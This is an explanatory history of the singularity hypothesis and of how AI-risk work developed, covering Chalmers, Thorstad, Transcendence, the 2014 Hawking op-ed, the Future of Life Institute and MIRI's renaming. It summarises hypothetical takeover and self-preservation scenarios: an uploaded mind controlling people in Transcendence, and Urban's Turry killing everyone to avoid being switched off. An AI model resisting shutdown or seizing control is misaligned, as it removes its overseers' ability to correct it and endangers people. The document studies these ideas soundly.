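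The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord tried to refute the whole argument with the theory of computation. An ordinary computer cannot produce a machine of a more powerful mathematical class, so he concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, and that machines much more intelligent than Einstein could belong to it too.

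Others objected to the amount of attention given to the singularity. Daniel Dennett thought people's dependence on the internet was more pressing, and McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify having about a hundred people think hard about it, leaving thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

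Some contributors considered what would follow an intelligence explosion. Shanahan (2012), an AI researcher at Imperial College London, recalled Wittgenstein's remark that people could not understand a lion even if it could talk, because its way of life is so different. He thought a machine much cleverer than people would be even harder to understand. But he also suggested that such beings might pass beyond philosophical puzzlement. Chalmers noted that these beings seemed to hold the Buddhist and Wittgensteinian views that Shanahan himself favoured, and joked that by the same reasoning they would certainly be dualists, like him.

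None of the 26 commentaries concentrated on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers called this a "mild disappointment", because he thought the success of his argument might depend largely on it. The best challenge he reported came from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley, who applied Good's reasoning to education. If someone trained a superteacher, better than all existing teachers at every kind of teaching, the superteacher could train an even better one, leading to a "teaching explosion", which hardly anyone expects. Chalmers suggested that pupils' brains may set a limit, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better. Machines might escape the first problem, since engineers can give them more hardware, but the second is a doubt about the proportionality thesis itself.

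### *Singularity Hypotheses*

Also in 2012, the academic publisher Springer released *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart. Many of its essays came with a short response by another writer, which suited the subject because its supporters and critics seldom published in the same places. Hanson commented on a chapter in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute argued for an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil responded to Theodore Modis, who argued that apparently exponential growth eventually flattens out.

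The editors also reprinted the AAAI panel's findings as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012). The comment printed with it expressed a hope that neither the panel nor the Singularity Institute would have fully shared. Its writer thought the most important way to ensure a good outcome was to build better tools for people and computers to work together. The writer also saw no need to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, as people did about climate change, because more and more people would get involved anyway, mostly for happy reasons.

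The book's most useful contribution for later writers may have been its definition of a singularity hypothesis. The editors proposed that any such hypothesis has three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will cause a break in human history. By this definition, Kurzweil and Good have different hypotheses, because Kurzweil's quantity is technology in general and Good's is the intelligence of machines. Evidence about computer prices bears directly on Kurzweil's hypothesis, but it bears on Good's only if cheaper computing makes machines more intelligent.

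### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, applied that definition to intelligence. He granted much of what earlier critics had disputed, including the notion of general intelligence and the possibility of machines approaching the human level. He disputed the predicted growth in intelligence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, he pointed out, it would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold. Many advocates expect faster growth. In one model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, intelligence increases a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

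He gave five reasons for doubt:

- **The size of the claim:** A forecast of such extreme growth needs correspondingly strong evidence. In 1960 a well-known model of population growth implied that the number of people would become infinite by 2026.
- **Harder discoveries:** Researchers usually find the easy ideas first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s.
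- **Bottlenecks:** One slow component can hold back a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm and cannot speed up the rest, it can become at most ten times faster.
- **Physical limits:** The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes circuits overheat.
- **Small returns on computing power:** Exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady, linear improvements in chess, Go, weather forecasting and the prediction of protein shapes.

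Thorstad illustrated the last point with the number of transistors on the best chips, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, a claim he thought few people would believe.

He then argued that Chalmers's example of Turing cannot show that gains would continue through dozens of generations, because it is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Thorstad also thought that Chalmers had confused intelligence with the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing, but they did not design computers. Both criticisms are fair, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support.

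Thorstad's own evidence has weaknesses too. Every additional 400 points in a chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially when measured by its odds of winning. Chalmers had warned in 2010 that such an argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. The chess results don't show which scale is right, though Thorstad can reasonably ask the advocates to choose one and defend it.

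The point about harder discoveries is also less decisive than it looks. Thorstad cited an economic study which found that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The capacity of chips doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. If AI research followed the same pattern, and each doubling of the machines' ability also doubled the amount of research they did, each doubling would take only a little over half as long as the last. Progress would slow only if each doubling increased the amount of research by less than 14 per cent. Harder discoveries therefore rule out an explosion only if Thorstad is also right that greater computing power adds little to what machines can do.

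### Replies to Thorstad

Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, who had commented on drafts of Thorstad's paper, and a co-author replied to it in 2025 with *Rebooting the Singularity*. They separated a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argued that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with AI safety. For the strong version, they offered evidence of rapid progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions under which growth would be very fast. This addresses Thorstad's complaint that advocates had assumed fast growth without arguing for it.

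The abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position, that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but it is credible that self-improving AI systems could soon become capable enough to affect safety.

Thorstad had prepared an answer to such moderate versions. If machines improve more slowly, people have more time to respond and rival projects have more time to catch up, so one machine is less likely to gain control of the world. If machines turn out less powerful, someone has to explain how they could kill everyone. He noted that a growing number of writers think even a deliberate attempt to do so with every nuclear weapon would probably fail. If the danger is far off, later generations may be better placed to deal with it.

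These replies show how much the argument has changed since 2010. Chalmers's AI++ had to be as far above people as people are above mice, whereas Davidson and his co-author think a much smaller change could be dangerous. Their forecast is more plausible as a result, but it needs a separate argument about what the machines could do to people. In October 2025 Thorstad restated his case in an interview with Haimes (2025), *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, and urged people to concentrate on existing problems such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarian governments.

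### Whether the subject became respectable

The intelligence explosion became a subject on which philosophers could publish. Chalmers reprinted the part of his paper about moving minds to computers as *Mind Uploading* in a Blackwell book (Chalmers 2014), and the whole paper appeared again in a 2016 collection on the singularity. Thorstad's article came out in *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal with no special interest in consciousness or futurism. Thorstad probably would not have written a 20-page critique for it if nobody in the profession took the idea seriously.

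*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz 2014) traces the project of that name, a long-term programme of studies on AI and society, to the AI researchers' panel of 2008–09. It groups the panel's work under near-term concerns, speculative long-term outcomes, and law and ethics. The panel put long-term questions on the agenda of established researchers, though only as one topic among several.

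Most of the organisations that took up the subject used other names for it. Thorstad listed eleven organisations where the singularity hypothesis had influenced discussions of AI risk, including university centres in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley and the AI company Anthropic. None of their names includes the word "singularity", and several refer to existential risk, the future of humanity, the governance of AI or AI safety. Bostrom's 2014 book, which did much to make AI risk a serious topic, was called *Superintelligence*. Philosophers kept using the older word mainly as the name of a hypothesis to attack or defend.

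The name "Singularity University" could still mislead careful readers. Thorstad, for example, wrote that the singularity hypothesis had been a primary subject of research at the Singularity Institute and Singularity University.

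## The film Transcendence and the scientists' op-ed of 2014

The Hollywood thriller *Transcendence* brought the singularity to cinemas on 18 April 2014, with Johnny Depp as a scientist who becomes a superintelligent machine. The film lost money and most critics disliked it. Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used its release to warn that creating AI might be the last event in human history. Within nine months, a new institute had brought leading AI researchers together and secured $10 million for research on AI safety. The film probably contributed little to this beyond giving the scientists a good time to publish their warning.

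### An uploaded mind

Depp's character, Will Caster, predicts that a conscious computer will bring about a singularity, which he calls "transcendence". Terrorists who oppose the technology shoot him with a radioactive bullet. Before he dies, his wife Evelyn uploads his mind to a computer and connects it to the internet. Over two years the uploaded Will makes himself far more capable, takes over a desert town, heals the sick and begins to clean up the planet. He can also control the people he has healed. His old friends, the FBI and the terrorists join forces to destroy him with a computer virus, although this will also shut down the internet. They succeed only because Will accepts the virus, and the ending suggests that he meant well.

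The film depicts a loose version of an intelligence explosion. Will starts as a human with human affections, whereas the Singularity Institute had worried about machines whose goals were never human. In a review, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute called Will's rise a fairly "soft takeoff", meaning that he gains power gradually (Baum, 2014). Many writers expected a real superintelligence to be more powerful, and people might never get a chance to switch it off.

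Baum thought the film's most interesting question was whether the characters should have destroyed Will. He thought they were wrong if the internet was permanently gone, because they had given up any chance of settling space to get rid of a machine that was mostly doing good. But if people could rebuild the internet, he thought the characters were right, because they had gained time to think about AI more carefully.

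The director, Wally Pfister, flew two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, to Los Angeles to check the science. They spent ten hours going through the script line by line, according to Zeitchik's *Los Angeles Times* feature, *Transcendence raises concerns of the digital age*. One of them, the neuroscientist Jose Carmena, explained in Sloan Science and Film's *Transcendence* that recording Will's brain would really mean opening his skull. But the film had to be suitable for teenagers, so they devised something that only looked invasive. The other adviser, the engineer Michel Maharbiz, said that the film's self-repairing solar cells would need an implausible amount of energy.

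The film's upload remained impossible even with their advice. Christof Koch, a brain scientist, pointed out in The World's *Scientists are starting to worry about 'conscious' machines* (2014) that nobody could yet accurately simulate a worm with only 302 nerve cells. A human brain has about a quadrillion connections between its cells. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, thought the film's scientists used about 25 electrodes to record Will's brain.

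The film cost between $100 million and $150 million and took $103 million worldwide, only $23 million of it in North America. Cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales, so the film lost money, perhaps $35 million, or as much as $100 million by one estimate. Only 19 per cent of 228 reviews were favourable, and most complaints were about the story's logic. A favourable review published by IEET, a transhumanist institute, called the film much better than average science fiction and suggested that critics had expected too much.

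### How the op-ed came about

The plan for a public warning predates the film's release. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) traces it to 15 March 2014, when about thirty students, professors and others met at Max Tegmark's house near Boston. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was founding the Future of Life Institute with his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn, who had agreed to donate up to $100,000 a year. The group decided that its first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. Frank Wilczek, another MIT physicist and a Nobel laureate, suggested starting with an opinion article.

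Tegmark recruited Hawking and Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI. *The New York Times* and many other American newspapers rejected the article, so Tegmark posted it on his *Huffington Post* blog. Arianna Huffington, the site's founder, put it at the top of the front page. Tegmark doesn't mention *Transcendence* in his account of the article's origin, so the authors may have added the film to make an existing argument topical.

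### The argument

*Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) appeared on the film's opening weekend. Hawking, Tegmark, Russell and Wilczek began with familiar achievements, such as self-driving cars, Watson's victory on *Jeopardy!* and voice assistants on phones. They expected these to look minor beside what was coming.

The scientists argued that because human intelligence has produced everything civilisation has to offer, machines that magnify it might help to end war, disease and poverty. They wrote that "success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history", but that it might also be the last. They mentioned nearer problems, including autonomous weapons and economic upheaval, before turning to superintelligence.

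The scientists pointed out that no physical law prevents particles from performing more advanced computations than a human brain does. They cited Good's argument that superhuman machines could repeatedly improve their own design. Such machines, they wrote, might outwit financial markets and political leaders, or develop weapons that people could not understand. They argued that the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it and in the long term on whether anyone could control it.

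The scientists ended by arguing that hardly anyone was preparing for advanced AI. If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would do more than promise to leave the lights on. Yet there was little serious research on AI risk outside four nonprofit institutes: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and the Future of Life Institute.

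Three of the four authors were physicists, so they were qualified to claim that physical law permits superintelligence. But that claim doesn't show how soon superintelligence might arrive or whether machines would improve themselves explosively, the point Thorstad later attacked. Russell was the only author with professional expertise on those questions. The alien analogy also assumes an arrival date, which the op-ed had not established for AI. Its practical conclusion doesn't depend on a date, though, because even a modest chance of losing everything would justify more research than four small institutes could do.

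The authors had ties to those institutes that the biographical notes under the article did not mention. Moss (2014), in a notice for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, listed Hawking, Tegmark and Russell as advisers to the Cambridge centre. The Future of Life Institute was about five weeks old and run by volunteers, and the article was its first project. Readers could easily have mistaken the list of institutes for independent advice, though the ties do not weaken the article's argument.

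### Two versions and one use of "singularity"

*The Independent*, a British newspaper, published the article again on 1 May, as Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*. A reader who posted it on LessWrong, in *Hawking on AI*, noticed that the text was almost the same as the earlier one. The changes were small:

| | *Huffington Post*, April | *The Independent*, May |
|---|---|---|
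| Headline | A pun on the film's title, with no names | Hawking's name, the film's title and the question "are we taking AI seriously enough?" |
| Dismissing intelligent machines | Potentially "our worst mistake ever" | Potentially "our worst mistake in history" |
| The institutes | "Small" nonprofits | Nonprofits |
| Who should act | All of us, not only scientists, industrialists and generals | All of us |

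*The Independent*'s headline presented its question as a quotation from Hawking, but the sentence does not appear in the article, which he wrote with three others.

Both versions of the op-ed use the word "singularity" once, in quotation marks, to mean an intelligence explosion. They credit the term to Vinge and equate it with what the film calls transcendence. Neither version mentions Kurzweil, 2045 or living forever, the subjects that had dominated the magazine covers and documentaries a few years earlier.

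Others reintroduced the word "singularity". The Humanist's *Cosmic Quest* introduced Tegmark as someone who had warned about "the technical singularity". Symons's *What's the big deal with artificial intelligence?* quoted James Hamblin of *The Atlantic*, who said he already had a hundred thousand worries and asked, "Do I seriously need to add to that a singularity?" Tegmark had no general objection to the word. He used it freely in an essay for the website Edge, and in *Life 3.0* he treated it as another name for an intelligence explosion.

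### What followed, and what caused it

Tegmark wrote that the article's place on the *Huffington Post* front page "triggered a wave of media coverage" that lasted for the rest of 2014. Symons, writing soon after the second version, thought it had received only modest attention. The table lists the main events that followed and the evidence linking each to the article.

| Date | Event | Connection with the article |
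|---|---|---|
| 24 May 2014 | The Future of Life Institute holds its public launch at MIT | Same organisation |
| 2 August | Elon Musk tweets that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons | None known; he was recommending Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
| October | Musk says that with AI "we are summoning the demon" | None known; he was answering a student's question |
| December | Hawking tells the BBC that full AI could end the human race | Same author |
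| 2–5 January 2015 | AI researchers meet in Puerto Rico | Same organisers |
| 11 January | The institute's open letter becomes public | Reuses part of the text |
| 15 January | Musk's $10 million gift becomes public | Tegmark had contacted him after the August tweet |
| Late January | Tim Urban publishes "The AI Revolution" | None known |

Musk is the most doubtful example in Tegmark's wave of publicity. He was evidently interested in AI well before the article, since he had tried to buy DeepMind before Google did and appears briefly as himself in *Transcendence*, in a scene filmed in 2013. Tegmark also places the publication of Bostrom's book in the autumn, after the wave had begun, but quotes the August tweet in which Musk recommended it. The book, rather than the article, could therefore have been causing the publicity earlier than Tegmark's summary suggests.

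Hawking's December warning repeated the article's central argument. According to The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, he told the BBC that AI "would take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster. The interview also covered the new software that helped him to communicate, so the BBC had a reason to interview him apart from the film and the article.

### Puerto Rico and Musk's money

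The institute's influence on the events of January 2015 is much clearer. Tegmark and his colleagues wanted researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on work they could start. They held a conference at a beach resort, barred journalists and chose the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Tallinn paid for it so that attendance would be free, and Russell helped attract leading researchers from universities and companies.

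The meeting brought together people who had mostly kept apart in 2009. At least ten people in the group photograph had spoken at a Singularity Summit, including Yudkowsky, Vassar, Bostrom, Vinge, Hanson and Hassabis. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI study, sat on a panel about superintelligence with four of those speakers. In a poll, the median participant expected human-level AI by 2055, though some thought it would take hundreds of years.

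Almost everyone there signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and more than 8,000 people eventually signed it. The letter repeated, nearly word for word, the article's passage about magnifying human intelligence, but left out the warning that success might be the last event in history. Newspapers illustrated the story with Terminators, although the letter's most alarming word was "pitfalls". A longer document attached to the letter discussed the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

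Musk almost withdrew on 27 December, when he told Tegmark by phone that he feared a safety programme would give people a false sense of security and let reckless researchers carry on. After they talked it through, he emailed an offer of $5 million over three years, then asked whether he should make it $10 million. That was about six times what MIRI had raised in donations in the year to February 2014. Musk announced the gift in Puerto Rico without giving the amount, because his company SpaceX was about to launch a rocket and did not want competing publicity.

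About 300 teams applied for a total of roughly $100 million, and Open Philanthropy added to Musk's money. The first round gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, according to Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute*. The number of applications is good evidence that money could attract researchers to the subject, though some applicants had probably relabelled work they already wanted to do.

Tegmark's history probably exaggerates his institute's importance because he was telling the story of his own project. He wrote that earlier work on AI risk had come mainly from a few independent thinkers and had little effect on most AI researchers, which is broadly fair but leaves out the AAAI study. Selman had instead attributed his colleagues' change of mind to machine perception beginning to work. The institute may have succeeded partly because it invited researchers just as their own results were making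 the subject harder to dismiss. Impett's *Prometheus Wired*, a critical essay in *New Left Review*, rejected the idea that the movement had arisen naturally among concerned engineers. The guest list partly supports him, since people from outside the laboratories had started the movement.

### Tim Urban's essay

Tim Urban wrote Wait But Why, a popular blog illustrated with stick figures. His two-part essay, "The AI Revolution", explained superintelligence to readers who were unlikely to read Bostrom's book. The first part used Kurzweil's argument about accelerating change to argue that major technological change would come sooner than they expected. The second drew heavily on Bostrom and described two extreme outcomes, immortality and extinction.

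Urban illustrated the second outcome with Turry, an imaginary machine that a small company builds to practise writing notes by hand. Turry becomes superintelligent and kills everyone because people might switch it off and stop it writing notes. The story illustrates Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, and it shows the danger of a badly chosen goal more clearly than *Transcendence* does.

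Urban said he would mostly avoid the word "singularity" because it was confusing and many people who thought about AI had stopped using it. By his account the first part took three weeks, so he had begun before the open letter appeared. But he quoted the warnings from Hawking and Musk, and the two men's fame probably helped him convince readers that the subject was serious. Tegmark later credited Urban with partly inspiring a chart in *Life 3.0* that sorts people by when they expect superhuman AI and whether they would welcome it.

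### What AI researchers objected to

Andrew Ng, a member of the AAAI panel who became chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He also told Tegmark that the worry was a distraction that could slow AI progress. Tegmark generally answered such objections by saying that people insure their homes without expecting a fire, and that researchers should start early because some safety problems might take decades to solve.

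That is a good reply if early research is cheap and useful. It does not fully answer Ng's second objection, because frightening the public can damage a field in ways that a few research grants do not. The calmer open letter addressed this concern better than the article had. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who thought one-sided reporting had unfairly damaged the field's reputation, signed it. As his signature shows, people could sign without believing that superintelligence was a serious threat, so the 8,000 names are weak evidence of fear.

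Rodney Brooks told the 2007 Summit that the question was "when", not "if". In December 2014 he told Tegmark that he was 100 per cent sure superhuman AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, and refused to lower the figure to 99. Tegmark answered this kind of certainty with the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a fair warning against claiming to be 100 per cent sure, though one famous mistake cannot show how often experts are wrong about the future.

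Russell told the public radio programme *Science Friday* that senior AI researchers who had never expressed concern publicly were privately starting to take the issue seriously. He did not name them, but the signatures eight months later make his report more believable.

### Whether the film helped

The scientists' op-ed appeared on the opening weekend of *Transcendence*, when a famous cast and a large publicity budget had already made the film news, so it could benefit from that attention before anyone knew how well the film would sell. Although the film failed by Hollywood's standards, it still reached a large audience. At $10 a ticket, its $103 million gross represents about ten million admissions, roughly three times *Time*'s circulation when the magazine put the singularity on its cover.

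The best evidence that the film had a direct effect is Russell's radio interview, which would not have taken place without it. *Science Friday* invited him and Koch to review the film in *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014), broadcast on 9 May. Russell used the time to describe machines that improve themselves beyond human understanding, and compared controlling them to controlling a nuclear chain reaction.

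The film's effect on its own audience is less clear. Baum argued that people tend to underestimate dangers that have never occurred, because they cannot picture them, and that films can help. He added that people who can picture an unfamiliar danger often overestimate it. Viewers of *Transcendence* may equally have become less worried, since, as Maharbiz observed, "in the end the machine wasn't so bad". The box office figures and reviews don't show how viewers' opinions changed, though a survey before and after the film could have.

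Hawking's name seems to have mattered more than the film to the article's spread. Both versions opened with *Transcendence*, but only the second had Hawking in its headline. The news agency UPI and the trade magazine *Electronic Design*, whose writer had not seen the film, both reported on the second version. The website io9 also quoted that version in its headline, *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'*, which does not mention the film. However, *The Independent* may simply have been easier for journalists to notice than a blog.

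## Why AI risk organisations stopped using the word

The scientists' 2014 op-ed used the word "singularity" once, in quotation marks. The Singularity Institute, which had done most to connect the word with AI risk, had already dropped it from its name, becoming MIRI in January 2013. Bostrom deliberately avoided the term in *Superintelligence*.

There are at least five possible reasons. The contract with Singularity University required a new name, the word had come to mean several things, the public connected it with Kurzweil and utopian hopes, it put off academics and donors, and the Institute was turning to technical research. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

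### The offer came before the forum thread

On 19 June 2012 the Institute asked LessWrong readers for new names in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. The date comes from a link on *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, an earlier request to name the Institute's rationality training group. Singularity University had approached the Institute with its offer in late 2011, more than five months before the June post.

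| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Singularity University offers to acquire the Summit |
| 11 May 2012 | Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell publishes a long criticism of the Institute |
| 19 June 2012 | The Institute asks LessWrong readers for alternative names |
| Late June 2012 | The Institute moves its website to singularity.org |
| 6 December 2012 | Singularity University announces the purchase |
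| 30 January 2013 | The Institute announces the name MIRI |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |

The offer may have prompted the thread, but the post does not mention it. Its writer said that the Institute "almost certainly" would not change its name within a year, but it did so in a little over seven months. The writer may not have expected a sale to include the name, or the talks may have been confidential. The Institute's move to singularity.org a few days after the post suggests that it had not yet decided to give up the word. The better web address would also have made the name more attractive to a buyer, though there is no evidence that this was the reason for the move.

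The contract therefore explains the timing of the Institute's name change, but not the thread's complaints about the word, which appeared almost six months before the sale. It also did not affect what Bostrom called his book.

Neither party announced any limit on using "singularity" as an ordinary word. In MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser thanked supporters for helping the Institute "work toward a positive Singularity". The January 2013 newsletter still described a volunteer's work translating texts about "the Singularity". But MIRI's *March Newsletter*, the first after it announced its new name, uses the word only in the names of organisations and the Summit, and in an old web address. One newsletter is a small sample, but it suggests that the staff changed their vocabulary along with the name.

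MIRI later edited its old documents, but it seems to have replaced only the organisation's name, since "a positive Singularity" still appears in the September newsletter.

### Kurzweil and the many meanings

The June post gave an example of the trouble the name caused. A potential supporter sent the Institute's summary of its case to an AI researcher and asked whether the organisation was serious. The researcher replied with a criticism of Kurzweil's curves, apparently without reading the summary, which did not mention accelerating change. The Institute's researchers mostly had no firm view on Moore's Law. The writer blamed the success of *The Singularity Is Near*, which had led most people to associate the word "singularity" with accelerating change.

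One reader of the thread thought that the researcher might have read the summary after all. It described an AI that would "snowball, creating a cascade of self-improvements", which could easily remind someone of Kurzweil's curves. If so, the Institute needed a clearer summary more than a new name. The reader suggested adding a line about safe AI research to the top of the website, which would take almost no effort, and asked for better evidence than anecdotes before the Institute risked changing its name.

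The word's reputation is a bigger problem than its several meanings. A writer can define an ambiguous word in the first paragraph, but a reader who has already dismissed Kurzweil may not get that far. Another commenter pointed out that explaining the different kinds of singularity could make matters worse, because to an outsider it might sound like a doctrinal quarrel among people obsessed with technology curves.

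In the press release announcing the sale, Muehlhauser gave only the milder reason, that the word's meaning had "broadened". The release came from Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, so Muehlhauser could hardly say in it that Kurzweil had made the word embarrassing. The thread is better evidence of what the staff thought, because its writer was addressing supporters.

The University had helped to broaden the word's meaning. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, the University uses "singularity" to mean little more than the disruption when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox reported that the University's graduates would say "I was at Singularity last week", as others might say they had been at Harvard. He wrote that Yudkowsky called the University's work "technoyay". Fox concluded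 that it was time to stop using the word "singularity".

In the replies to *The Singularity Wars*, Fox acknowledged that people at the Institute had influenced his opinion, apparently of the University. He was therefore not an independent witness, but he had noticed the administrative nuisance himself, because for months he had typed siai.org when looking for the Institute and reached the Self Insurance Association of Illinois.

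Fox admired how the two organisations settled the matter. He compared the sale to the economist Ronald Coase's theory that if people can trade a right cheaply, it will end up with whoever values it most. The University wanted the word for its business, while the Institute had begun to find it a burden. One donor also approved of the sale, and expected to give more to MIRI than if it had kept the Summit. That donor was glad to be rid of the conference, but did not complain about the word.

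### Did the name put off academics and donors?

Several people in the thread thought the word "singularity" put people off. One had seen "a prestigious academic type" dismiss the Institute because of its name. The writer's friend in Britain avoided the word when discussing AI risk because people there thought Kurzweil's version of the singularity was "a bit mental". Another commenter thought a famous researcher or donor might support the Institute's work but not want to be publicly associated with the word.

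These reports are plausible but mostly second-hand, and they come from people who were already reading LessWrong. The name also attracted some people. One reader said it brought in clever people who liked thinking about the distant future, and believed that Louie Helm, who became MIRI's deputy director, had found the Institute that way. Another had once confused Yudkowsky with Kurzweil and thought better of the Institute because he assumed Yudkowsky had written character recognition software.

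Some academics objected to the idea itself. The AAAI panel of 2009 was sceptical of both an "intelligence explosion" and a "coming singularity", so a new name would not have won over its members. MIRI still had trouble with its reputation more than three years after changing its name. In a 2016 review, Open Philanthropy reported that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers dismissive of the central problem MIRI worked on, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI.

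### GiveWell's objections

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) is the most detailed account of why a potential funder turned the Institute down. It appeared on LessWrong five weeks before the naming thread. In it, GiveWell's co-director explained why he would not recommend the Institute to donors. He used "singularity" only in the names of the Institute and the Summit, and did not object to the word.

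Karnofsky made three main objections to the Institute's argument:

- **Friendly AI would still be extremely dangerous.** He imagined that the Institute had a proof that its AI was safe, and that 100 highly qualified people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way.
- **AI could be a tool.** Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. A more powerful AI could do the same, calculating which action would best achieve some aim and displaying the answer. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that the Institute had assumed, without much argument, that advanced AI would be an agent.
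- **The scenario was too specific.** Ordinary software might change the world so much before general AI arrived that earlier theories of Friendliness would be useless. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet, or even before the computer.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90 per cent figure. His first objection also supports more caution about building AI, a conclusion the Institute could accept. The second was more damaging in 2012, because in it he proposed a safer design that the Institute had hardly discussed. Some of the Institute's defenders answered that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. Karnofsky replied that people so reckless would ignore a theory of Friendliness too, so the remedy was better security. But a careful company might build an agent because its customers wanted the work done for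 them.

Karnofsky also saw no evidence that the Institute's staff were as unusually rational as they seemed to believe, and he was troubled by the 2009 theft of more than a fifth of that year's budget. He thought withholding money would probably serve the Institute's mission better than giving it. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing.

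The word may have hurt the Institute indirectly. Supporters had cited Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive backers, but after watching both men at Summits, Karnofsky concluded that they probably disagreed with the Institute. Thiel wanted faster innovation, while Kurzweil expected safety to come from openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky suspected that they supported the Institute because of the Summit or because they generally liked ambitious technology. The Institute's name and conference were broad enough to attract people who disagreed with it, which made the two men's support less convincing.

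He had not objected to the word in 2010 either. In a post and comments on the GiveWell Blog, he called it a shame that many people laughed off the risks of AI. He was bothered instead that arguments for charities working to prevent human extinction seemed likely to sound equally good whatever the facts were.

### How the Institute became MIRI

The June post offered four names to start the discussion: the Center for AI Safety, the I.J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. Many readers liked the first. The second honoured Good, who had described the intelligence explosion, but one reader thought the initials might stand for "It's Just". Several thought the third sounded like research into buildings.

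Other suggestions included Yudkowsky's Army and the Center for Slightly Less Probable Extinction. One reader proposed CRISIS, for Catastrophic Risks in Self-Improving Software, and liked that it explained the Institute's work in a sentence. Someone replied that it sounded like Hollywood and that they would prefer a "bland but respectable" name.

When the Institute announced its new name, MIRI, it acknowledged that the name did not explain its work in any detail and called this "a feature, not a bug". Researchers had told it during market research that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that an organisation's work can change. MIRI pointed to the general names of respected bodies such as the Santa Fe Institute and the Stanford AI Laboratory. It also liked that the new name was easy to spell and pronounce and suited its growing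 interest in technical research.

MIRI did not say how many people it had asked or which names it had tested. The "partisan" remark may not have been about the word "singularity". It applies at least as well to the Center for AI Safety, because a researcher who joins an organisation with "safety" or "risk" in its name seems to have taken a side before starting work. MIRI's research on names is therefore better evidence of why it chose a neutral name than of why it gave up the old one.

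Fox also liked the new name because it avoided the term "artificial intelligence". Software companies had shunned the term after the "AI winter", when enthusiasm and money for AI collapsed around 1990. He had worked for one, co-founded by someone with a master's degree in AI, where nobody used it even in private. "Machine intelligence" was too rare to have acquired the same bad reputation, so the Institute had dropped "two taboo words at once". But he thought the name might be too broad, since it would suit any AI laboratory, including one trying to build AI as fast as possible.

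The term "artificial intelligence" soon came back into favour, and "AI safety" became the usual name for the field. Two other organisations later took names from the June post, or close versions of them. One was AI Impacts, a forecasting group that MIRI helped to fund, and the other was the Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit in San Francisco that took its name in 2022.

### Bostrom and the university groups

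Bostrom wrote near the beginning of *Superintelligence* that people had used "singularity" confusedly in many different senses and that it had gained an almost millenarian "aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and connotations had nothing to do with his argument, so he preferred more precise terms. He kept "intelligence explosion" and devoted a chapter to how quickly one might happen.

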